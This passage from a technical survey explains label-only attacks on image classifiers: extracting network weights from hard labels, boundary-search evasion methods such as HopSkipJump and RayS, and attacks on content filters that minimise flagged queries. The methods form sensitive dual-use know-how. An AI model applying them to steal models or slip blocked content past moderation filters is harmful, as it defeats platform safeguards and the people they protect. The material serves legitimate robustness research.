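| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 99.744% |

The last column gives the share of 100,000 random inputs on which the copy and the target agreed. Each input was 784 values drawn from a normal distribution, so it looked like noise, not like a digit or a piece of clothing. If a network gives most noise the same label, even a bad copy could score well. The recovered weights are stronger evidence. Ito and colleagues recovered every hidden unit that was on for more than 1 percent of random inputs. After they scaled each weight vector to length 1, the largest error was less than 0.00001. They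 suggested that the remaining disagreements came from numerical errors and from units that were almost never on. But the four-layer MNIST network had no such units and its copy had the lowest agreement, so numerical error is the more likely cause there.

Almost all the queries went into collecting bends, at about 265,000 per bend. Measuring the boundary's angle on both sides of a bend takes nearly 1,600 binary searches when there are 784 features, and each search has to be very precise. The later stages together took at most about 20 million queries. The total rose sharply for the six-layer networks because the researchers chose to collect 20 times as many bends. They named collecting bends with fewer queries as an important goal for future work.

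These are enormous numbers of queries for networks with only about 14,000 parameters. At the 50 cents per 1,000 queries that Sethi and Kantardzic paid Google, copying a four-layer network would cost about $2.7 million and a six-layer one about $53 million. At 1,000 queries a second, collecting the answers would take about two months for the four-layer network and more than three years for the six-layer one.

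### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

Computing time is a practical limit, as is the number of queries. With n bends, the original grouping method compares up to about n²/2 pairs, and each comparison is slow. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (August 2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues describe two faster methods. The first uses only the boundary directions at two bends, two at each. If the same unit caused both bends, its weight vector is a combination of the two directions at each bend, so the four directions span at most three dimensions instead of four. The second method calculates an approximate weight vector from each bend and checks whether two of these vectors are nearly parallel.

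The second method took about a minute to group 2,000 bends, while the original took about 847 hours. The researchers estimated that the original would need about 94 years to group 100,000 bends for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, far more than the weeks its inventors had expected. Their own attack on that layer took 6.4 hours, though they still used the network's parameters to find the bends. These results suggest that a polynomial-time attack can be impractical, and that a better algorithm can make it practical without changing the number of queries.

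The same paper extended label-only extraction to convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image, and max pooling keeps only the largest output in each neighbourhood. Many units share the same kernel, so bends caused by different units give information about the same weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues used this overlap to recover both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries.

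Their attack assumed that the attacker knew the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers). *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the recovered weight vectors can reveal the architecture too. If a unit reads a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, its weight vector has non-zero entries only in that patch, which gives the size of the kernel. The distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. Patches cut off at the edge of the image show that the network adds a border of zeros. Where two outputs compete in max pooling, the vector combines two patches, and the distance between them helps determine the size of the pooling area.

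Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, whether the attacker had scores or only labels, and needed few extra queries. The networks attacked with only labels had just two convolutional layers, all with 5-by-5 kernels and the same kind of pooling. The study also included a more varied network with three convolutional layers, but the attacker had scores for that one. The researchers consider the problem of unknown layer sizes already solved for fully connected networks.

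### What a faithful copy is worth

The remaining assumptions rule out most ordinary services. The attacker must be able to submit any list of numbers, including values that no image contains, and the target must process them with high precision. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a binary search on a single value ends after eight steps. Those levels are far too coarse for measuring the angle of a boundary to several decimal places. The targets are also weak classifiers by current standards. The CIFAR-10 network classified 52 percent of test images correctly, while Carlini and colleagues cite 99.5 percent for a leading model of a different design.

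If an attacker did obtain a faithful copy, they would effectively have white-box access to the target. In Demontis's formula for transfer, R would be close to 1, so an attack calculated on the copy would work about as well as one calculated on the target. The attacker could also search distant parts of the boundary for weak points.

Full recovery takes far more queries than an attacker needs for evasion alone. The complete extraction by Ito and colleagues that used the fewest queries took about 830,000 times as many as Papernot's substitute for MetaMind's digit classifier. Full recovery makes more sense for someone who wants to steal the model itself, or who plans so many attacks that the number of queries per attack becomes small.

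The extraction experiments didn't test whether an input altered to fool the copy would also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues judged their results by the accuracy of the recovered weights and signs, and Ito and colleagues also measured label agreement. High agreement on random noise doesn't guarantee that such an input would work on the target, since the copy's few errors may lie close to the boundary. Moving the input further past the copy's boundary would help, as it does with any substitute. Always-on units require more caution, because an attacker who searches the copy for unusual inputs could end up in the rare region where such a unit switches off and the copy is wrong.

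## Searching along the boundary of image classifiers

To get one particular photograph misclassified, an attacker only needs to find the part of the decision boundary nearest to it, not copy the whole network. Label-only attacks on image classifiers search for that part directly, without a separate exploration phase. The attacker starts with an image that the target already misclassifies and uses the target's answers to bring it closer to the original photograph. The attacker can stop once the difference is small enough. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific one chosen in advance.

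### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and described it as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks trained on ordinary photographs. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, redrawn until the model labels it differently from the original photograph. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model already puts in the desired class.

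Suppose the current image is at an l2 distance of 10 from the original. The attacker takes a sideways step of perhaps 1 unit in a random direction, adjusted to keep the distance at 10. If the target still gives a wrong label, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original, perhaps to a distance of 9.9, and queries again. If the label is still wrong, the new image becomes the current one. Otherwise the attacker discards it and draws another direction.

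The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary must bend noticeably within one step, so the attack shortens these steps. It also shortens the inward step when that step fails too often, and it has converged when the inward step approaches zero.

The final images were about as close to the originals as those made by white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues tested 250 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the typical change per value was about 0.0003, compared with about 0.0003 for DeepFool and 0.0005 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, two leading white-box methods. All three changes are far smaller than the smallest step between colour values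 in an ordinary image file, so these results apply to a model that accepts unrounded numbers.

The Boundary Attack's weakness is the number of queries it needs. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, also on a ResNet-50, its typical change was still about 0.007 per value after 20,000 queries. An attacker can learn something about where the boundary runs from a failed step, but the attack discards that information.

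### Measuring which way the boundary faces

HopSkipJump, an attack Chen and colleagues published in 2019, also uses the failures. In each round, the attacker finds the boundary by binary search between the current image and the original, estimates the boundary's normal (the direction at right angles to it), and steps along the normal into the misclassified region. The next round's binary search then starts from a better point.

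To estimate the normal, the attacker sends n probes, each a tiny step from the boundary point in a random direction u of length 1. Let y be +1 if the target misclassifies the probe and −1 if it gives the original label. The estimate is

(y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ + … + yₙuₙ) / n

Multiplying by −1 reverses the directions that point back towards the original class, so all the terms lean towards the misclassified side. Their components along the boundary tend to cancel.

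For example, suppose that the true normal is (0, 1), so a probe is misclassified if its second number is positive.

| Direction | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The average is (−0.1, 0.7), about 8 degrees from the true normal.

Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If the point lies slightly inside the misclassified region, more than half of the probes come back +1, and the random directions no longer cancel properly. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average label ȳ from each label:

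[(y₁ − ȳ)u₁ + … + (yₙ − ȳ)uₙ] / (n − 1)

Suppose the directions (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) are labeled +1 and (0.6, −0.8) is labeled −1. The simple average is (0.3, 0.6), which is 27 degrees off. Subtracting the average label, 0.5, gives corrected weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and the estimate becomes (0, 0.67), which points in exactly the right direction. The correction rarely works this perfectly. It helps most when the labels are very uneven. When all the labels agree, the simple average is pure noise and the corrected estimate is zero.

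Estimates are much rougher with thousands of features. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculated how well n signed directions at right angles to one another capture a gradient in D dimensions. The average squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth is

[1 + (2/π)(n − 1)] / D

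A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so averaging 100 probes gives a direction whose cosine with the true one is about 0.14, or an angle of 82 degrees. A single random direction has a cosine of even 0.1 only about once in 70 million tries, so averaging 100 weakly informative probes is a far better use of queries than waiting for one good direction.

In the toy fraud check, the normal helps the attacker find a boundary point closer to the original. The original is the refused payment of $800 at 500 km, and binary search has found a boundary point 4.12 units away. From there, a step of 2 units along the normal leads to an accepted payment of $368 at 93 km. A binary search back towards the original ends at $523 and 239 km, 3.81 units from the original. Two more rounds reduce the distance to 3.68 and then 3.62, close to the minimum of 3.58.

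HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate the normal to the boundary. It sends 100 probes in the first round and 100√t in round t. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, its binary search takes about 26 queries in each round. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore covers about five rounds, and 5,000 covers about 16. The attacker can send all the probes for one estimate at once, whereas the Boundary Attack needs the answer to each query before the next can be chosen. About half of the probes get the original label, which carries no extra penalty here but matters when a service penalises rejected queries.

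The table shows the median l2 distance from the original for 100 ImageNet photographs, again on ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

A distance of 2.30 amounts to about 1.5 of the 255 steps in an image file for each colour value.

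HopSkipJump also assumes that the target accepts unrounded pixel values. Each probe's length is the current distance divided by the number of features. At a distance of 9.75, a probe differs from the boundary point by 0.00006 in total, so saving it as an ordinary image would erase the difference. An attacker limited to image files needs larger probes, which give worse estimates where the boundary curves.

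### Searching by direction

Ray search describes the same problem differently. From the original image x, the attacker draws a straight line, or ray, in some direction θ and measures how far along it the label changes. This defines a function

g(θ) = the smallest distance r at which x + rθ/‖θ‖ is misclassified

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g.

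Cheng, Le and colleagues introduced this approach, now known as OPT, in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018). The distance g usually varies continuously, so the attacker can estimate its slope by measuring it in two nearby directions. The label itself jumps from one value to another, so it has no slope for standard optimisation methods to follow. The method needs no gradient from the target and also worked on ensembles of decision trees. But each measurement of g takes a binary search, which must be very precise when the distances being compared are nearly equal.

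*Sign-OPT* (2019) replaced the comparison with a single query. If g(θ) is known, the attacker goes the same distance in a slightly different direction and checks the label. A wrong label means the boundary is closer that way. In the fraud check, the first ray reached the boundary after 4.12 units. Going 4.12 units in the direction that lowers both features equally leads to $509 at 209 km, which the check accepts, so the boundary must be closer in this direction. The attacker tests many random changes of direction and averages them with weights of +1 or −1, much as in HopSkipJump. The paper reported 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the leading attacks at the time, many of which needed over 20,000 per image.

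*RayS* (Chen, 2020) introduced a ray search for attacks limited by l-infinity distance. The best such attack often changes every value by the full permitted amount, so RayS considers only directions made up of +1s and −1s. The fraud check has four such directions. The best one lowers both features equally and reaches the boundary after 2.67 units, which is the smallest l-infinity change that works.

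A photograph has far too many such directions to test them all. RayS starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs of large blocks of values, keeping a flip if it brings the boundary closer. It then repeats this with blocks half the size. Going from two blocks to 64 takes only 126 flips. Because each candidate moves every value up or down by the same amount, rounding to the values an image file can store should do less damage than it does to HopSkipJump's tiny probes.

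Wang, Zuo and colleagues pointed out in *ADBA* (2025) that an attacker can compare two directions without measuring the distance to the boundary in either. The attacker tries both at the same distance, and if only one causes a misclassification, that direction is better. If the attacker picks a distance at which each direction has an independent 50 percent chance of crossing the boundary, exactly one will cross half the time, so the attacker needs two tries on average. Each try takes two queries, so a comparison takes four on average. In the paper's experiments the average was between 3.4 and 3.9, compared with about ten for the binary search in RayS.

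### The shape of decision regions

These methods would struggle if the boundary were jagged or the decision regions were disconnected. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi et al., 2017) found evidence against both. The researchers connected images of the same class by continuous paths that never left the class's region. They also found that the boundary near a typical image is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. They tested a limited set of images, so the paths don't prove that every region is connected. Even a connected region can have a complicated shape, so a search along its boundary may still get stuck far from the point closest to the original image.

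Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance from an image to the boundary in many directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images and networks they had full access to. For each image they looked for the shortest way to the boundary, then for the shortest way at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance along random mixtures of these directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in between, though between some pairs of directions it lay much further away. The results leave out many mixtures that would have needed impossible pixel values.

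The curvature was uneven, as the earlier work had suggested. The boundary bent much more within the set of directions in which it was close than within random sets of directions. It was also more curved near adversarial examples than between two ordinary images. Architecture and accuracy affected these measurements much less than the training method did.

This shape saves an attacker queries in several ways. Random probes mostly explore flat directions, so a rough estimate of the normal is useful despite its large error along the boundary. Because the boundary is flat, the attacker can also take longer steps before measuring again. The attacker can use a nearly optimal direction instead of searching for the best one, since the boundary is close in many directions.

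The GeoDA attack relies more heavily on flatness because it treats the nearby boundary as a plane. In tests by Xu and colleagues on the ImageNet network Inception-v4, its average l2 distance after 2,000 queries was 20.1, compared with 44.5 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, the distances were 9.7 and 11.7. On Swin Transformer, a network with a different design, GeoDA's distance was smaller than HopSkipJump's at first but larger by the end, at 19.1 compared with 10.6. One plausible explanation is that a flat approximation is good enough for large early improvements, but curvature matters more as the attacker tries to reduce the distance further.

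### How many queries an attack takes

A query count means little without the dataset, the model, the distance measure and the largest change allowed for a success. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) reviewed 20 attacks in *Back in Black* and found that papers define success differently. Some count any misclassified image, however large the change, while others also limit the distance or the number of queries. An attack with a 100 percent success rate may therefore be weaker than one with a 92 percent rate under stricter limits.

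*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks under the same rules. The table shows their untargeted success rates on 200 ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50. An attack counted as successful only if its l-infinity change was at most 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an image file.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
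|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Much of the new method's lead comes from how it starts. Before making any queries, it generates a random pattern based on the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail. It then flips signs in groups that follow this pattern, whereas RayS divides the image into equal blocks. With a limit of 1,000 queries, half of its successful attacks took 36 queries or fewer.

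An attack's results can differ greatly between papers, even with the same kind of network and the same limit. ADBA took an average of 249 queries in these tests but 794 in those of Wang and colleagues. The discrepancy is larger for HopSkipJump. Its inventors reported a median l-infinity change of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, which implies success on more than half of the images at a limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 21 percent, and Wang and colleagues measured 12.7 percent with 10,000 queries. Different network weights, different settings, or the choice between HopSkipJump's l2 and l-infinity versions could explain this.

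Average query counts can also be misleading when they include only successful attacks. In the ADBA tests on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump had a lower median than RayS, 401 queries against 721. But HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7 percent of the images, compared with 98.8 percent for RayS, so its median covers only the easiest images.

The attack's success also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues attacked a version of CLIP, which classifies pictures by matching them with text, using photos of everyday objects in unusual settings. Under the same l-infinity limit of 0.05, their untargeted attack succeeded on 39.5 percent of images with 50 queries and 78.5 percent with 1,000. It reached 100 percent only with 40,000.

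Xu and colleagues tested l2 attacks on Inception-v4, whose input has 268,203 values, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Their own attack, ARS-OPT, is a ray search with momentum. It predicts the next direction from the trend of earlier steps and estimates the slope there. The table shows average l2 distances, and the threshold for success was a distance of about 16.4.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
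|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT, fewer dimensions | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |
| ARS-OPT with two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

The version with fewer dimensions draws its random changes from a space of 9,408 dimensions. By the formula for the squared cosine, the same number of probes captures about 28 times as large a share of the gradient, as long as the useful directions lie in that smaller space. The surrogates gave the search an even better start in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks they helped most at first, but the version with fewer dimensions did better with 20,000 queries.

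### Choosing the wrong label in advance

Targeted attacks take more queries than untargeted ones because the attacker has to reach the region of one particular class. With 1,000 possible classes, a random direction from the photograph will rarely lead to that region. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was 10.95 after 20,000 targeted queries, which was larger than its median distance after 1,000 untargeted queries.

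Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tested directions made up of the signs (+1 or −1) of the differences between a photograph and another image. On ImageNet, following such a direction from the photograph reached the desired class 10.1 percent of the time if the other image belonged to that class, and 0.5 percent otherwise. GuidedRay therefore starts with an image from the desired class and makes copies that are rotated, cropped, recoloured or have added noise. It checks the direction calculated from each copy with one query, and when one reaches the desired class, it continues with the search from RayS.

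The table shows targeted success rates for an attacker with one example of the desired class. The l-infinity limits were 0.03 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset and model | GuidedRay, 500 queries | GuidedRay, 1,000 | GuidedRay, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% | 51.8% |
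| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

The ImageNet limit allows changes of up to 51 steps out of 255, four times the limit in the untargeted tests, but most attacks still failed within 5,000 queries. RayS without an example image never succeeded on ImageNet. With 30 images of the desired class, GuidedRay's success rate there rose from 40.2 to 77.4 percent. In this setting, knowing more about the target class helped as much as thousands of additional queries.

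### Robustly trained models

Adversarial training reduces success rates much more than it slows the attacks down. GuidedRay's targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries fell from 81.0 to 5.7 percent, and HopSkipJump's from 51.8 to 1.2 percent, when Yuan and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under the same limit of 0.03. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images, which may explain the drop. It also made the boundary flatter, which should make it easier to search, but if the boundary lies outside the permitted distance in every direction, the attack will fail however many queries it makes.

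Chen and colleagues found a similar limit on an adversarially trained MNIST network. With 50,000 queries and an l-infinity change of at most 0.3, untargeted HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0 percent of the digits. An iterative gradient attack with full access to the network succeeded on only 7.4 percent, so HopSkipJump's lack of access to the network's parameters was not the main obstacle.

Label-only attacks do much better against defences that rely on gradient masking. One such defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, which leaves some gradient attacks without useful gradients. On an MNIST network trained this way, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86 percent of the digits with 1,000 queries and 99 percent with 50,000, again with a limit of 0.3.

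This makes label-only attacks a useful check on claims of robustness. When Chen ran RayS on several recently proposed defences, the models classified up to 28 percentage points fewer images correctly than under a standard white-box attack. A defender who had tested only with gradient-based attacks would have overestimated the protection.

### What the proofs of convergence assume

Some of these attacks have been proven to converge, but only under conditions that real targets don't fully meet. The main theorem for HopSkipJump assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient and that there are only two classes. The score difference that defines the boundary must also be smooth, with a gradient that is never zero there. A ReLU network breaks the smoothness condition at every crease in its boundary. A second theorem shows that the gradient estimated from labels points the right way on average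 as the probes shrink towards zero, provided that the attacker starts exactly on the boundary.

Even under ideal conditions, the attack may not find the nearest point on the boundary. The theorem guarantees only that the line from the original image will eventually meet the boundary at right angles. If an image lies between two stretches of boundary, one 2 units away and the other 5, the attack can converge to the farther one.

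Xu and colleagues proved a faster rate for an idealised version of ARS-OPT. After T rounds, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof requires the distance g to be smooth and convex. A convex function's value halfway between two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs. Even a flat boundary breaks this rule. If the boundary is the horizontal line one unit above the original, g is 1 in the direction (0, 1) and 1.67 in the direction (8, 6). Halfway between them, at (4, 3.5), it is 1.52, which is above the average of 1.33. The assumption can still be reasonable for small changes around the best direction. In the experiments, the plain version of ARS-OPT clearly beat Sign-OPT on Swin Transformer, but in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 it was slightly behind from 4,000 queries onwards.

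Liu and colleagues proved that their search is more efficient on average than one with equal blocks, assuming that the gradient's signs form coherent patches and that the starting direction already agrees with those signs slightly better than chance. They also calculated that, for a CIFAR-10 image, about 15 trillion random directions of +1s and −1s are enough to guarantee a 50 percent chance that at least one has a cosine of 0.1 or more with the gradient. In their tests on the much larger ImageNet images, RayS typically succeeded after 263 queries, so this kind of guarantee is a poor guide to how many queries an attack will need.

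## Content filters where rejected queries cost more

The query counts so far treat every query alike, which makes sense if a service charges a fixed fee for each one. But on a social network with a content filter, someone who keeps uploading images that the filter blocks may soon lose their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that an attack's total number of queries is an incomplete measure of the burden on the attacker.

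They call a query flagged if the target assigns it to a class that it filters out. Only the target's answer matters. A photo of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography is a flagged query, and a pornographic image that gets through is not. The cost of an attack is then

cost = c₀Q + c₁F

where Q is the total number of queries, F is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the price of any query and c₁ is the surcharge for a flagged one. If the surcharge is 100 times the basic price, an attack with 1,752 queries, of which 953 are flagged, costs as much as 97,052 ordinary queries. The surcharges make up 98 percent of that.

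### How many queries the standard attacks waste

Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flagged queries in attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so they treated each photograph's own class as the blocked class. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median distance of 10 in l2 or 8/255 in l-infinity.

| Attack | Distance measure | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
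|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | l2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | l2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | l-infinity | 328 | 244 | 74% |

HopSkipJump uses over 90 percent of its queries to estimate the boundary's normal, and the filter flags about half of those. In RayS, about two thirds of the sign flips fail to bring the boundary closer, and each failure results in a flagged query.

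Earlier attacks also look different when judged by their flagged queries. The corner search for convex spam filters can rule out evasion at a given cost only if the filter flags the corners, so it has to send messages that get flagged to prove that its result is near-optimal. Sethi and Kantardzic's anchor points attack had very few queries flagged on Qsar, but about half on Spambase.

### Finding a threshold when one answer is expensive

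Many of the avoidable refusals come from binary search. In the toy fraud check, the attacker looked for the boundary on the line between an accepted payment of $200 at 100 km and a refused one of $800 at 500 km. If this line has 1,000 equally spaced positions, binary search finds the crossing with ten queries, four of which the check refuses. An attacker who starts at the accepted end and moves one position at a time needs 429 queries, but only the last is refused. The attacker can compromise by moving 32 positions at a time until the first refusal, then going back one jump and continuing in single steps. This takes 27 queries, two of which are refused.

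This is a version of the egg-dropping puzzle, which asks for the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking, given a limited number of eggs. A flagged query is a broken egg. With 1,000 floors, binary search takes about ten drops and typically breaks five eggs. The two-stage scan takes up to about 63 drops and breaks two, and the full scan takes up to 1,000 and breaks one. If r is the surcharge divided by the basic price, the costs are

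- binary search: 10 + 5r
- two-stage scan: 63 + 2r
- full scan: 1,000 + r

Binary search is the most efficient method until r reaches about 18, the two-stage scan is most efficient between about 18 and 937, and the full scan is most efficient above 937. These figures use a typical number of flagged queries for binary search but upper limits for the scans. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, the scans stop halfway on average, and the crossover points fall to about 7 and 490.

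Other strategies lie between these three. *(α, β) Fibonacci Search* (Efraimidis, 2010) finds the lowest cost a search can guarantee when the two answers have different prices. One example uses crash tests to find the speed at which a car's airbags open. Each test costs €500 if the airbags stay closed and €1,500 if they open. The best strategy costs at most €7,000, compared with €9,500 for binary search.

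His method counts how many positions an attacker can tell apart with a given budget. Suppose an accepted query costs 1 and a flagged one costs 100 in total. After the first query, an attacker with a budget of k has either k − 1 or k − 100 left, so the number of positions is

G(k) = G(k − 1) + G(k − 100)

with G(k) = 1 for budgets below 100, which can't cover a flagged query. G first reaches 1,000 at k = 240. The two-stage scan costs at most about 261, so it is already close to the best possible guarantee at this price. Binary search can cost 1,000 if all ten answers are flagged.

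### Fewer flagged queries, sometimes a million others

Debenedetti and colleagues built scans into the existing attacks. This cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 across their tests, which also included a dog detector and an explicit-image detector. The table shows approximate counts for ImageNet, calculated from their reported ratios.

| Attack | Search | Flagged queries | Other queries |
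|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Original | 244 | 84 |
| RayS | Two-stage scan | 138 | 77 |
| RayS | Full scan | 103 | 287 |
| OPT | Original | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| OPT | Two-stage scan | 1,216 | 22,000 |
| OPT | Full scan | 686 | 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump | Original | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump | Two-stage scan | 1,222 | 24,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Full scan | 611 | 1.1 million |

RayS with a two-stage scan needs fewer queries of both kinds because it doesn't always need the exact distance to the boundary. Once a new direction is clearly better than the old one, the attack can stop scanning, often before making any flagged query.

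HopSkipJump was harder to adapt. About half of its random probes are flagged, so the attacker learns about two bits per flagged query, while a full scan over 10,000 positions gives about 13 bits for one flagged query. The researchers therefore replaced the probes with OPT's distance measurements. OPT needs the most total queries of any attack in the first table, but with a full scan it makes fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump.

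They also proved that, under smoothness assumptions, OPT's method of estimating the slope needs D² times fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's, where D is the number of features. For an ImageNet photograph, D² is more than 20 billion, but the measured advantage was about a factor of two, so the proof can't be used to estimate the size of the saving.

The full-scan versions of RayS and HopSkipJump make fewer flagged queries but more queries overall, so they save money only if the surcharge on flagged queries is high enough. Full-scan RayS avoids 141 flagged queries and makes only 62 more queries in total, so it saves money even if the surcharge is half the price of an ordinary query. Full-scan HopSkipJump avoids 342 flagged queries but adds more than 1.1 million others, so it saves money only if the surcharge is at least 3,300 times the price of an ordinary query.

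### Attacks for any price ratio

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that these attacks treat ordinary queries as free. They calculated that 100 flagged posts on X (formerly Twitter) might get ten of an attacker's accounts suspended, while a million ordinary posts would use up the daily limit of about 400 accounts. A million queries are clearly not free, although the comparison is a little unfair, since an account that has reached its daily limit works again the next day and a suspended one may not.

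The framework in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026) takes the cost ratio as an input. Let c be the total cost of a flagged query when an ordinary one costs 1, so c equals 1 + r. The framework's asymmetric search queries a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the accepted end of an interval, rather than the midpoint. If a flagged query costs three times as much as an ordinary one, the attacker queries a quarter of the way along. The query is then less likely to be flagged than one at the midpoint, and if it is flagged, it eliminates three quarters of the interval. The method becomes binary search when the costs are equal and a full scan when c is very high.

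The next table shows the average cost of each of the four methods on the puzzle with 1,000 positions, assuming the threshold is equally likely to be at any position.

| Full price of a flagged query | Binary search | Two-stage scan | Full scan | Asymmetric search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 509 | 41 |
| 100 | 505 | 227 | 599 | 258 |
| 1,000 | 5,005 | 1,990 | 1,498 | 1,498 |

Salmani and colleagues write that their way of splitting the interval minimises the expected cost, but their theorem proves only an upper limit on that cost. The middle row contradicts their claim, because the simple two-stage scan costs less at a price of 100. Asymmetric search still costs much less than binary search at all three prices. When they tested the two searches as part of an attack at a price of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much.

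Salmani and colleagues' other change matters more because it affects HopSkipJump's random probes. They move the centre of the probes slightly away from the original image, into the accepted region, so most probes are accepted and the rare flagged ones are more informative. If 10 percent are flagged, the attacker learns 4.7 bits per flagged query instead of two. Debenedetti and colleagues had thought it hard to reduce the share of flagged probes without already knowing the boundary's shape.

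Flagged probes get more weight to balance the average. If 90 percent of the probes are accepted, each accepted direction gets a weight of 0.1 and each flagged direction gets −0.9. This is HopSkipJump's usual correction for uneven labels, apart from a constant factor.

The table shows median l2 distances on one ImageNet network for attacks with the same total budget. The adapted versions use both changes.

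| Full price of a flagged query | Total budget | HopSkipJump | Adapted HopSkipJump | GeoDA | Adapted GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 3.21 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 4.02 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 10.80 | 5.78 |

The changes make little difference when flagged queries have a low cost, and GeoDA does slightly worse at a cost of 2. At costs of 100 and 1,000, the changes roughly halve the distance. For HopSkipJump at a cost of 1,000, the new search alone reduced the distance to 19.07 and the new probes alone to 14.62. The adapted attacks also beat the full-scan version of HopSkipJump at costs of 10,000 and 100,000, and when the researchers counted only flagged queries.

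On a vision transformer, a network with a different design, adapting HopSkipJump reduced the distance from 18.3 to 2.7 even though rejected queries had a weight of only 2. That weight is too small to explain a sevenfold improvement, so the original attack may have been poorly tuned for that network.

### The price of a flagged query

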